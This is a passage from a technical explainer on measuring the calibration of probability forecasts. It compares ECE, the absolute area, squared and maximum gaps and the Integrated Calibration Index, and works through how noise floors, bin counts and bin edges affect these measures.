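The ECE is lower because half the forecasts fall in the first two bins, where the gaps are small. The two bins with gaps of 0.15 contribute more than a third of the area but only about a fifth of the ECE.

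The area and the ECE can differ by much more than this. For the curve c(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, the area is 0.125 regardless of how the forecasts are distributed. The ECE is close to zero if all the forecasts are near 0.5, where the curve crosses the diagonal, and 0.25 if they are all 0 or 1. The ECE can also exceed the largest possible area. For example, it is 1 for a forecaster who always says 0 about events that always happen.

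The ECE is suited to measuring how far off a forecaster's probabilities were for the people who received them. A weather service that gives a 5% chance of rain on most days should care most about its 5% forecasts. Austin and Steyerberg similarly argue that poor calibration in a range with few predictions should not disqualify a model that is excellent for the large majority of patients.

The area is the better choice when the mix of forecasts may change. Suppose the forecaster in the example moves to a wetter place and the counts in the table reverse, with 60 forecasts at 0.95 and 20 at 0.05. If the calibration curve stays the same, the ECE rises from 0.070 to about 0.083, while the area remains 0.080. The area is also better for comparing two forecasters who answered different questions, one mostly about unlikely events and the other about events with near-even odds. It also makes sense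 when the rare forecasts matter most, as with a high predicted risk of death.

The area is noisier than the binned ECE. One extra event in any bin changes the binned ECE by at most 1/n, here 0.005. It can change the area by w_k/n_k, the bin's width divided by its number of forecasts, which is 0.010 in a bin of ten forecasts and less than 0.002 in the first bin. The four bins from 0.5 to 0.9 hold only 40 of the 200 forecasts but contribute half of the area.

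Some measures from machine learning are compromises between the absolute area and the ECE. Lane describes a "region-balanced" ECE that gives all bins equal weight but ignores those with too few forecasts. With a minimum of 20 forecasts per bin, only four of the ten bins in the example would qualify, and their average gap is 0.075. Another measure, the imbalanced calibration error, raises each bin's share of the forecasts to a power α before averaging. It equals the binned ECE when α = 1 and weights all occupied bins equally when α = 0, which gives the absolute area if the bins have equal width and none are empty. The value of α depends on how evenly the outcomes are split. With 67 events in 200, α is 0.92 and the result is 0.071, barely different from the ECE. Both measures are harder to explain than the area and the ECE, and reporting those two together seems more informative.

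### Squared and maximum gaps

Averaging absolute distances is one way to summarize the curve. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) give a more general method in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*. The analyst picks a function that measures the distance between the forecast and the true frequency, usually the absolute or squared difference, and then takes its average over the forecasts or its largest value. The analyst can also restrict the calculation to one region of the scale.

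Squaring the gaps gives large ones disproportionate weight. Taking the square root at the end returns the result to the scale of probabilities, which makes it easier to compare with the absolute area. Suppose one forecaster has the curve c(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Another is perfectly calibrated up to 0.8, but events forecast above 0.8 happen 50 percentage points less often than forecast.

| | Absolute area | Root of squared area | Maximum distance |
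|---|---|---|---|
| Off nearly everywhere | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.25 |
| Off only above 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

The second forecaster is better by the absolute area and worse by the other two measures. Such reversals also occur with uncontrived curves and with other measures. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) compares three other miscalibration statistics, one of them a squared version of another, and finds that any two of them can rank the same predictors differently. No calculation can settle which order is right. Squaring is appropriate if an error of 0.5 does more than five times the damage of an error of 0.1, and the absolute distance is appropriate if harm grows in proportion to the error.

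For the 200 forecasts, the width-weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.0080, and its square root is 0.089. Weighting by the number of forecasts gives 0.0060 and a root of 0.077. Some papers report the squared version without taking the root, which makes calibration look better. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that the squared sum never exceeds the absolute one, because a gap is at most 1 and squaring it cannot make it larger. The squared error of 0.0080 and the absolute area of 0.080 come from the same table, so the smaller number does not indicate better calibration.

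The maximum gap in the example is 0.15, in the bins from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 0.8. Lane considers the maximum most suitable for safety-critical uses, where the worst case at any level of confidence matters, but warns that it is erratic on small test sets. In the example, just one more event in each of those two bins would have reduced both gaps to 0.05 and the maximum to 0.10.

The signed measure also has a count-weighted version, the expected signed calibration error. On the 200 forecasts it is −0.010, which is the 67 events that happened minus the 69 expected, divided by 200. If each bin uses its mean forecast, the choice of bins doesn't change the result, because the signed gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts, always add up to the overall event frequency minus the overall mean forecast. Lane reports that one research group averages the measure over many bin widths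 to make it steadier, but under that condition the averaging has no effect. A signed value much closer to zero than the ECE, as here, means that the forecasts are too low in some parts of the scale and too high in others.

### The Integrated Calibration Index and the heart-attack study

Medical statisticians often prefer a smooth curve to bins. Austin and Steyerberg fit one by local regression, which estimates the event frequency at each point from the cases with similar predictions. They define the Integrated Calibration Index, or ICI, as the area between this curve and the diagonal, weighted by the density of the predictions. The formula is the same as for the ECE, so the ICI and the binned ECE estimate the same quantity.

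In practice, the integral is computed as the average, over patients, of the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the height of the smoothed curve at that prediction. Three companion measures, E50, E90 and Emax, are the median, 90th percentile and maximum of the same differences. The statistician Frank Harrell had proposed Emax earlier, and had suggested in a single sentence the average, which his R package calls Eavg.

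Austin and Steyerberg tried these measures on models that predict whether a patient admitted with a heart attack will die within 30 days. They fitted four kinds of model to 9,298 patients admitted between 1999 and 2001, using 33 characteristics such as vital signs and laboratory results. They tested the models on 6,932 patients admitted in 2004 and 2005. Two of the models were logistic regressions, one with straight-line effects and one with splines, which let the effect of a measurement such as blood pressure follow a curve. The other two, random forests and boosted trees, combine many decision trees.

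| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, straight-line | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression, splines | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forests | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

Random forests have the worst ICI of the four and by far the best Emax. The breakdown by level of risk explains how both can be true. For patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, random forests and spline regression both had an average distance of 0.006. For those between 5% and 10%, the average distance was 0.025 for random forests and 0.003 for spline regression.

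Above 10%, the two models' errors are distributed differently. For random forests, the median distance was 0.056, and both the 90th percentile and the maximum were 0.066, so the curve was off by a similar amount for most of these patients. For spline regression, the median was 0.020 and the 90th percentile 0.062, but the maximum was 0.227, so the largest errors affect at most a tenth of these patients. Those errors have little effect on the ICI, which averages over all patients, but they determine Emax.

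The range of the predictions probably contributes too. Spline regression predicted risks as high as 0.961, whereas random forests predicted none above 0.817. A model that makes no extreme predictions avoids large errors at the extremes, and a smoothed curve is least reliable at the end of its range, where there are few patients.

The evidence is stronger for the ICI ranking than for the Emax ranking. The difference in ICI between random forests and spline regression is 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.020. The difference in Emax is 0.161 in favour of random forests, but the interval runs from 0.334 in their favour to 0.049 against them, so chance could account for it. Emax also depends heavily on the smoothing. When Austin and Steyerberg switched from one local regression routine in R to another, the Emax of the straight-line model dropped from 0.238 to 0.158, while its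 ICI only dropped from 0.014 to 0.013. On this evidence, the ICI is the safer basis for choosing a model, unless a few very wrong predictions would be especially harmful.

The plain absolute area would have been awkward here because it gives predicted risks above 0.5 half of the total weight, however few patients have them, and random forests have no curve above 0.817. The ICI avoids both problems because it counts only predictions that the model made. But ICI values from different groups of patients, like ECE values, are not strictly comparable. Austin and Steyerberg suggest that researchers who have the individual data address this by computing each ICI with the distribution of predictions from one reference study. The absolute area amounts to the same adjustment with a reference in which every probability is equally common.

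They don't specify what ICI value counts as good calibration, because that depends on the clinical setting and the consequences of wrong predictions. They recommend the measure mainly for comparing models. Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)*, extend the ICI to cases where another event can prevent the one of interest, as when a patient dies of cancer and so cannot die of heart disease. Only the method of fitting the curve changes, and the ICI, E50 and E90 are still the mean, median and 90th percentile of the distances.

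### One name, several formulas

The names of these measures often cause errors. Most of the machine learning literature uses "ECE" for the count-weighted average, which is 0.070 in the example. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use it for the width-weighted sum, which they describe as an estimate of the area between the observed responses and ideal calibration. In their papers the E stands for "empirical" or "estimated". Lane describes the count-weighted ECE as the absolute area between curve and diagonal, but this is true only if every bin's share of the forecasts equals its width.

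The width-weighted sum has two versions. One measures each bin's width between fixed edges, while Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measure it from the lowest forecast in the bin to the lowest forecast in the next one, or to 1 for the last bin. In the example, the lowest forecasts are 0.05, 0.15 and so on, so nine bins have a width of 0.1 and the last has 0.05. The result is 0.075 instead of 0.080. Their method ignores the interval below the lowest forecast and assigns any other empty interval to the bin on its left, so it needs no separate rule for empty bins.

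The table lists the main names with the value each formula gives for the 200 forecasts, using fixed bin edges.

| What the formula does | Value | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gaps weighted by bin width | 0.080 | Absolute area; "ECE¹" (Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues); average calibration error, with equal-width bins |
| Absolute gaps weighted by share of forecasts | 0.070 | ECE; mean absolute calibration error; with a smoothed curve, ICI or Eavg |
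| Root of squared gaps weighted by share of forecasts | 0.077 | Root-mean-square calibration error; sometimes just "calibration error" |
| Largest absolute gap | 0.15 | Maximum calibration error; with a smoothed curve, Emax |
| Signed gaps weighted by share of forecasts | −0.010 | Expected signed calibration error; miscalibration score |

The average calibration error (ACE) in the first row comes from research on object detection in images. Detectors produce huge numbers of detections with a confidence near zero, which would dominate a count-weighted average, so researchers gave every bin the same weight. ACE also stands for "adaptive calibration error", which is an ECE with equal-mass bins. The "area-deviation" of Heese and colleagues is also a form of the absolute area, but they measure it between the drawn curve and the diagonal, so it depends on how the dots are joined.

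The term "miscalibration area" causes a more serious confusion. It comes from regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a temperature or a reaction energy instead of the probability of an event. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) describes the curve behind it. For each prediction, the model gives a distribution of possible values. The horizontal axis shows a target probability, say 0.9, and the vertical axis shows how often the true value was at or below the model's predicted 0.9 quantile. If the model's distributions are right, the curve is the diagonal. A variant of the plot shows how often the true value fell inside the model's prediction intervals.

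This curve looks like a reliability diagram and has the same diagonal, but a list of event forecasts and outcomes is not enough to draw it. It also responds to different faults. If a model predicts temperatures perfectly but attaches far too much uncertainty to them, the true value always lies at the median of the predicted distribution. The curve then stays at 0 for every target below 0.5 and jumps to 1, which gives an area of 0.25. According to *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), a deviation from the diagonal in this kind of plot is hard to interpret because it can mean that the stated uncertainties are wrong, or only that the analyst assumed the wrong shape of distribution for the errors.

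The two areas are also easy to confuse in software. skpro, a Python library for probabilistic prediction, has a metric called *AUCalibration*, which its documentation describes as the "unsigned area between the calibration curve and the diagonal". That description also fits the absolute area for event probabilities, but the function takes predicted distributions and computes the regression version. An area of 0.05 from this function is therefore not comparable to an area of 0.05 for a rain forecaster.

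## Choosing how many bins to use

For the same 200 forecasts, the binned ECE and the absolute area both depend heavily on the number of equal-width bins:

| Equal-width bins | Binned ECE | Absolute area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

An analyst could correctly calculate an ECE anywhere from 0.010 to 0.070, depending on the number of bins. Wide bins can hide miscalibration because forecasts that were too low cancel those that were too high before the absolute value is taken. In a narrow bin, the event frequency differs from the mean forecast by chance, and these differences inflate the ECE because their absolute values add up instead of cancelling.

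### Cancellation in wide bins

The cancellation is easiest to see in numbers of events. From left to right, the differences between the events that happened and the events expected from the forecasts in the ten bins are +3, −2, +2, −0.5, +0.5, −1.5, +0.5, −1.5, −0.5 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 14, and 14/200 is 0.070. With two bins, the first five differences add up to +3 and the last five to −5, which gives 8/200, or 0.040. With one bin, all ten add up to −2, which gives 2/200, or 0.010.

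The shape of the curve determines how much miscalibration a wide bin can hide. With unlimited data and forecasts spread evenly over the scale, the overconfident forecaster with c(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p has a true ECE of 0.125. A single bin gives 0 because the errors on the two sides of 0.5 cancel. Two bins give the full 0.125 because the curve crosses the diagonal at their shared edge. Five bins give 0.120 because only the middle bin contains errors of both signs, and those errors are small. A handful of bins is therefore enough for plain overconfidence or underconfidence.

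A curve that crosses the diagonal many times is much harder to detect. Chatterjee and Barber construct one where the event probability alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the forecast for 25 full cycles. The true average squared distance is 0.04. The version computed from K bins is at most 0.04 × K/25, which is 0.016 for ten bins and 0.008 for five.

No number of bins rules out such cases. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, show that for any set of bins fixed in advance, and any model whose forecasts vary continuously, there are data on which the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. The model's forecasts are too low in half of each bin and too high in the other half. Few real forecasters behave like this, but a curve with a few bumps narrower than a bin is plausible, for instance when people use 50% to mean "no idea" and choose 45%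 and 55% with more care.

### Why splitting a bin never lowers the binned ECE

With unlimited data, the contribution of bin k to the binned ECE is its share of the forecasts times its absolute gap, which equals

|∫ (c(p) − p) f(p) dp|,

where the integral runs over the bin and f(p) is the density of the forecasts. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of an integral is never larger than the integral of the absolute value:

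|∫ (c(p) − p) f(p) dp| ≤ ∫ |c(p) − p| f(p) dp.

Over all bins, the left-hand sides sum to the binned ECE and the right-hand sides sum to the true ECE, so the binned ECE never exceeds the true one. The two are equal if the curve stays on one side of the diagonal within each bin.

By the same inequality, splitting a bin never lowers the binned ECE. If the two parts have integrals a and b, the undivided bin contributes |a + b| and the two parts contribute |a| + |b|, which is at least as much. Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error cannot exceed the true error for squared and other powers of the distance as well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, proves this for the absolute distance and shows that the difference can be very large. In its example, the true ECE is 1/2, but two bins give ε/4 for a small number ε. A low binned ECE is therefore weak evidence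 of a low true ECE.

This does not apply to going from two equal-width bins to five, because the five bins do not subdivide the two. In the table at the start, that change lowers the binned ECE from 0.040 to 0.035. The five bins have no edge at 0.5, so the middle bin, from 0.4 to 0.6, combines a difference of +0.5 events with one of −1.5. These partly cancel, which removes one event from the total, or 0.005 from the ECE. Adding an edge at 0.5 to the five bins, so that the edges are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, gives 0.040 again. Ten equal-width bins subdivide both the two and the five, so their ECE must be at least as high as either.

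Binning can make the absolute area larger than its true value. Suppose events happen 20 percentage points more often than forecast when the forecast is below 0.01, and calibration is perfect from 0.01 to 0.1. The true area between 0 and 0.1 is then 0.002. If one bin covers this whole range and nearly all its forecasts are below 0.01, the bin's gap is close to 0.20. Multiplying that gap by the bin's width gives an area of about 0.020. The binned area doesn't exceed the true area if the forecasts are spread evenly within each bin.

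The triangle inequality also applies to the differences observed in a finite sample, so splitting bins either raises the binned ECE or leaves it unchanged, whether those differences come from miscalibration or chance. A higher value with more bins is therefore not proof of miscalibration that was averaged out in the wider bins.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the average value that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get through chance alone. To derive it, suppose that a bin holds n independent forecasts, all equal to p, and that events really do happen with probability p. The number of events has a binomial distribution, so the event frequency has mean p and standard deviation

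σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The gap is zero on average, but its absolute value is not. If n is large enough, the gap has approximately a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and its expected absolute value is

2 ∫₀^∞ x · exp(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π).

The factor 2 accounts for the negative gaps. Substituting σ gives

expected absolute gap ≈ √(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 0.80 standard deviations. For ten forecasts of 0.55, σ is 0.157 and the expected absolute gap is 0.126. The gap of 0.15 in that bin of the example is therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get. For 60 forecasts of 0.05, the expected absolute gap is only 0.022, so the observed gap of 0.05 in the first bin is more surprising, although it is much smaller.

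Weighting each bin by its share of the N forecasts and adding up gives the floor of the binned ECE:

floor ≈ √(2/π) · (1/N) Σ √(n_k p_k(1 − p_k)).

Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* to judge the calibration of neural networks that infer a scientific simulation's settings from its output. They cite the usual rule of thumb that the normal approximation is reliable if a bin has at least five expected events and five expected non-events.

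If the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, the floor is about 0.31√(B/N) for N forecasts in B equal-width bins. It doubles with four times as many bins and halves with four times as many forecasts. With ten bins, it is 0.031 for 1,000 forecasts and 0.010 for 10,000.

The floor also depends on the forecasts. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and small near 0 and 1, so a forecaster who mostly gives probabilities near 0 or 1 has a lower floor than one who mostly stays near 0.5. Two models tested on the same cases with the same bins can therefore have different floors, and part of the difference between their ECEs may be unrelated to calibration. For this reason, Boelts and colleagues recompute the floor for each model from the number of its predictions in each bin.

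### The floor for the 200 forecasts

When a bin contains several forecast values, their variances add up. The first of five bins, for example, holds 60 forecasts of 0.05 and 40 of 0.15, so the variance of its number of events is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 7.95. Its square root, 2.82 events, replaces the corresponding term in the formula. The results for the whole data set are:

| Equal-width bins | Binned ECE | Noise floor | Difference |
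|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.028 | +0.012 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.044 | −0.009 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.062 | +0.008 |

The "floor" is an average, not a minimum, so the name is slightly misleading. A calibrated forecaster falls below it about as often as above it, and this forecaster is below it with one bin and with five. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 200 forecasts would have an average ECE of 0.062, so this forecaster's ECE of 0.070 is not good evidence of an average error of 7 percentage points.

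Eight of the ten bins don't satisfy the rule of thumb for the normal approximation, but the exact binomial calculation gives the same total, 0.062. The totals match because the approximation is slightly too high in some bins and slightly too low in others.

With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an absolute area of about 0.088 on average (0.087 from the normal approximation and 0.089 from the exact calculation), which is larger than the observed area of 0.080. The corresponding average for the ECE is lower because the area, unlike the ECE, gives a bin of ten forecasts as much weight as a bin of 60.

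For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the expected squared gap in a bin is exactly p(1 − p)/n. Weighting by the bin's share of forecasts, n/N, makes its contribution to the floor p(1 − p)/N, regardless of how many forecasts it holds. In the example, these contributions total 0.0084, and the observed value is 0.0060. With ten bins, the absolute ECE is therefore slightly above its floor while the squared ECE is below its own, which is another reason not to read much into the 0.070.

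In the extreme case, every forecast has its own bin. Suppose the 200 forecasts differed slightly in the fourth decimal place, so that an analyst could separate them all. Each gap would then be the difference between a forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, and the binned ECE would be 0.279. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.253.

### Chance adds little to a large gap

Chance adds the whole floor to the true ECE only when the true gap is zero in every bin. In a bin with no true gap, chance raises the expected absolute gap by 0.80σ. The increase falls to 0.17σ for a true gap of σ, and to less than 0.02σ for a true gap of 2σ. This happens because any deviation from a zero gap makes the absolute gap larger, while chance shrinks a large gap about as often as it widens it, so those errors cancel in the average.

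Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, find that the upward bias in measured calibration error is worst for perfectly calibrated models. They simulated such a model, with confidence scores distributed like those of a real image classifier, and drew a million samples of 200 answers each. With 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was systematically large even though the true error was zero.

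With finite data, the binned ECE can be higher or lower than the true ECE. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that its expected value is at least as high as the value the same bins would give with unlimited data. That value is at most the true ECE. Limited data can therefore raise the binned ECE on average, while binning can lower it.

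### What happens on real and simulated data

Boelts and colleagues varied the number of bins for a model that infers how many servers are working at two stations of a simulated queue. On 1,000 test cases, the ECE rose from 0.025 with five bins to 0.059 with 50, while the noise floor rose from 0.019 to 0.056. The gap between them therefore shrank from 0.006 to 0.003, although someone who saw only the ECE might conclude that the finer bins had revealed twice as much miscalibration.

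Kumar and colleagues interpreted a similar rise differently. They adjusted an image classifier's confidence on one set of pictures, then tested it on 25,000 others from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and significantly higher with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. Reduced cancellation within bins probably explains part of the increase, but chance also produces larger values with more bins. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly over the scale, an uncorrected root-mean-square error on 25,000 cases is about 0.010 with 15 bins and 0.026 with 100. They report confidence intervals from resampling, which show how much an estimate varies but do not remove this upward bias. The rise is evidence of hidden miscalibration only to the extent that it exceeds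 the rise expected from chance.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of bin counts, measuring both the absolute area and its squared version. On simulated data with 32,768 forecasts, the values varied widely with the number of bins. They then compared a trained image classifier's confidence in its top answer with whether that answer was right, using ResNet18 and the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet. The images fall into a thousand classes of about 1,300 each.

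The calibration errors for the five single classes, which included night snakes, wild boar and sunglasses, changed enormously with the number of bins. For all the images together, the values were fairly stable from eight bins to 1,024. A likely reason is that the noise floor is higher when there are fewer images. If the confidence scores were spread evenly, the floor for 1,300 images would be about 0.025 with eight bins and 0.049 with 32. For the full data set, it would be below 0.001 with eight bins and 0.009 with 1,024. Real confidence scores cluster near 1, which leaves fewer images in the lower bins and makes the area noisier than it would be with evenly spread scores.

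Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned calibration errors are "unreliable and largely unusable" and recommend measures based on cumulative differences instead. Their results support a milder conclusion, since they concede that the binned values could be decent metrics for the full data set. The problem shrinks as the test set grows, from serious at a thousand cases to minor at a million.

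The number of bins can also decide which model looks better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) plots the usual calibration error of a set of predictors against the quality of their predictions, and the relationship reverses between five bins and 2,000. A plausible explanation is that the 2,000-bin result mostly reflects the noise floor, which is lower for predictors that give more extreme probabilities, while the five-bin result reflects larger errors that remain after averaging within each bin.

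### More data does not help if the bins shrink too fast

It is tempting to fix the number of forecasts per bin, say at 20, and add bins as the data grow. Each bin then always has the same amount of noise, and the average over bins never improves. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove this for the area. Suppose that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and that the bins become ever narrower as the sample grows, but that the number of forecasts per bin stays below some limit M on part of the scale. The expected squared error then approaches

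∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/ν(s) ds,

where ν(s) is the number of forecasts in the bin at s. On the part of the scale where ν is at most M, this integral is at least 1/M times the integral of s(1 − s), which is a fixed positive number. The absolute area is never smaller than the squared error, so it stays above a positive number too, however many forecasts there are.

They illustrate the theorem with bins of 16 forecasts each. The absolute area stayed about the same as the sample grew, and it was nearly equal for perfectly calibrated and miscalibrated data. For evenly spread calibrated forecasts, the formula above gives an area of 0.31/√16, or about 0.078. Real miscalibration much smaller than this hardly changes the absolute area.

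Chatterjee and Barber found the same for the squared ECE. They compared four rules for the number of bins: always 10, the square root of n, the cube root of n, and n/20, which puts 20 forecasts in the average bin. On simulated data with known curves, n/20 gave values that were persistently too high. Ten bins worked badly when the curve oscillated, and larger samples did not help because the cancellation remained. The square-root and cube-root rules both came close to the true value with enough data, but they needed much more for the complicated curves than for a simple one.

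They also tested four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. They compared each result with a bias-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews, which they treated as the true value. Using n/20 bins again gave estimates that were too high. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two. With the square root of n, the estimates gradually approached the reference value as the samples grew, while the cube root still left a noticeable bias for the two models on which ten bins did poorly. The best number of bins therefore differed between models doing the same task on the same reviews.

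### The cube-root rule

The number of bins should grow with the sample size, but more slowly. The usual recommendation is to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of forecasts, which follows from balancing the two errors.

Suppose there are B bins, each of width 1/B, and c(p) − p changes by at most L times any change in p. If c(p) − p keeps the same sign throughout a bin, no cancellation occurs there. If it changes sign, it is zero somewhere in the bin, and every point in the bin is within 1/B of that zero. The curve is then at most L/B from the diagonal throughout that bin, so the total error from cancellation across all bins is at most L/B.

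The error from chance is at most about 0.40√(B/n), where n is now the total number of forecasts. This limit gives every forecast the largest possible variance, that of a forecast of 0.5, and assumes that the bins are equally full. With more than two equal-width bins, forecasts cannot meet both conditions, so the actual noise floor is lower. The sum of the two limits is

L/B + 0.40√(B/n).

The first term falls as B grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives B^(3/2) = 5L√n, or

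B = (5L)^(2/3) · n^(1/3).

With this choice, both terms shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3). If the number of forecasts grows eightfold, the number of bins doubles and the error halves. Reducing the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many forecasts.

Futami and Fujisawa derive the rule rigorously, with the limit (1 + L)/B + √(2B log 2/n) for equal-width bins, where L is the steepness of the calibration curve. They obtain the same growth rate for equal-mass bins. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, extend the rule to outcomes recorded by people who sometimes make mistakes, as when several doctors label the same scan. They define L as the steepness of c(p) − p, as in the derivation here. This definition works better when a forecaster is too low by the same amount everywhere, because L is then 0 and a single bin measures the error correctly.

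The rule gives only a rate of growth, so it doesn't determine the number of bins. The cube root of 200 is 5.8, which suggests five or six bins for the example. But the formula with L gives 4 bins if L is 0.1, 11 if L is 0.5 and 17 if L is 1, and we can't know L without knowing the curve. The rule is also designed for the worst case, in which the curve crosses the diagonal in bin after bin. If the curve crosses only once, cancellation affects a single bin, and fewer bins are enough.

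The derivation also assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the curve has no jumps, which cannot be checked from data when no two forecasts are equal. Futami and Fujisawa assume that forecasts can take any value in a continuous range, which is untrue of people and language models that tend to give round numbers. The derivation is for the ECE. For the absolute area, a wide stretch of the scale with few forecasts can produce far more noise than 0.40√(B/n), so that stretch needs fewer bins.

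Roelofs and colleagues confirm by simulation that the number of bins giving the least biased estimate grows with the sample size. It also depends on the kind of bins, the spread of the forecasts and the true curve. They assume the true curve never falls, so their method uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which the event frequency never falls from one bin to the next.

### A much higher limit for a related test

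In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) arrives at far more bins for a related problem, the calibration of regression models that predict a distribution of possible values. For each case, the analyst computes the probability the model gave to values at or below the one observed. If the model's distributions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each of N equal-width bins should hold about n/N of the n cases. Kipnis measures miscalibration by ε, the area between the density of these probabilities and a flat line.

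The aim is to detect miscalibration of at least a given size ε, and not to estimate its size. Kipnis's test adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts and subtracts an allowance for chance. In large samples, its signal-to-noise ratio is about

u = nε²/√(2N).

More bins lower this ratio because they add noise. If R is the acceptable sum of the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing real miscalibration, u must be at least 2z, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. Solving for N gives the maximum number of bins:

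N_max = n²ε⁴/(8z²), rounded down.

In Kipnis's example, n is 5,000 and the density oscillates through 50 cycles around the flat line with an amplitude of 0.2, so ε is about 0.127. For R = 0.1, z is 1.645 and the maximum is 303 bins. The cube root of 5,000 would give only 17 bins, each spanning about three cycles, and nearly all the miscalibration would cancel. With 303 bins, about 96% of it remains, although the average bin holds fewer than 17 cases.

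The two numbers differ so much because an accurate estimate of ECE requires the noise left in the sum of absolute gaps to be small. A test can tolerate a lot of noise if its expected size is known, because the analyst can subtract it. Kipnis's limit also grows with the square of the sample size, much faster than the cube root.

The maximum of 303 bins depends heavily on ε. If the analyst wants to detect miscalibration half as large, the maximum falls to 18. With 200 cases and ε still at 0.127, the formula gives less than one bin, so no number of bins would make the test that reliable. The formula does not apply directly to event forecasts, because their noise varies with p(1 − p) and their bins usually hold unequal numbers of cases, but it shows why a number of bins that suits a test can be far too high for an estimate.

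### Using several bin counts

If the forecasts take only a few distinct values, and each value has enough forecasts, the best choice is one bin per value. Errors at different values then can't cancel, and finer bins give the same result. For the 200 forecasts, any number of bins that keeps the ten values apart gives an ECE of 0.070. With fewer bins, the ECE depends on which values share a bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidence was mostly 90, 95 or 100, so one more bin edge could separate a large share of the answers from the rest.

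When forecasts take many distinct values, reporting the ECE for several bin counts is more informative than defending one. The bins should be nested, as with counts of 5, 10 and 20, so that each step adds edges without removing any. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the bins reasonably full, each doubling multiplies the ECE by about 1.4, the square root of 2, because the noise floor grows at that rate. If the true gaps are large compared with the noise and the curve crosses the diagonal only a few times, the ECE barely changes. An increase well above the rise in the noise floor suggests that miscalibration was cancelling out within the wider bins, although in a small sample it can also be luck. The ECE of the 200 forecasts doubles from five bins to ten, but the whole increase amounts to seven events.

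## Choosing where the bins begin and end

Moving the boundary between bins can change the binned ECE even when the forecasts, the outcomes and the number of bins stay the same. Splitting the 200 forecasts at 0.5 into two bins of equal width gives a binned ECE of 0.040, while splitting them at 0.2 into two bins of equal mass, with 100 forecasts each, gives 0.020.

An edge at 0.5 separates forecasts that were mostly too low from forecasts that were mostly too high. With the edge at 0.2, more of the differences cancel. The 3 extra events at 0.05 share a bin with the 2 missing ones at 0.15, and the forecasts from 0.25 to 0.45, with 2 extra events between them, join the forecasts above 0.5. The nine possible edges between neighbouring forecast values give these results:

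| Edge between the two bins | Events minus expected, below | Events minus expected, above | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3 | −5 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | +1 | −3 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | +3 | −5 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | +2.5 | −4.5 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | +3 | −5 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 | +1.5 | −3.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | +2 | −4 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −2 | 0.010 |

Sampling noise alone would produce an area of about 0.028 with either the equal-width or the equal-mass pair of bins, so neither 0.040 nor 0.020 is strong evidence about the forecaster.

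The edges make no difference to the binned ECE if the forecasts are too high everywhere or too low everywhere, because no bin contains errors of opposite sign that could cancel. This may be why *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which tested language models on sentences designed to reveal gender bias, found very similar results with equal-mass and equal-width bins. The model was overconfident in most bins. By contrast, in an example from *Calibrate*, a model looks well calibrated with equal-mass bins but miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

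### Wide bins and the absolute area

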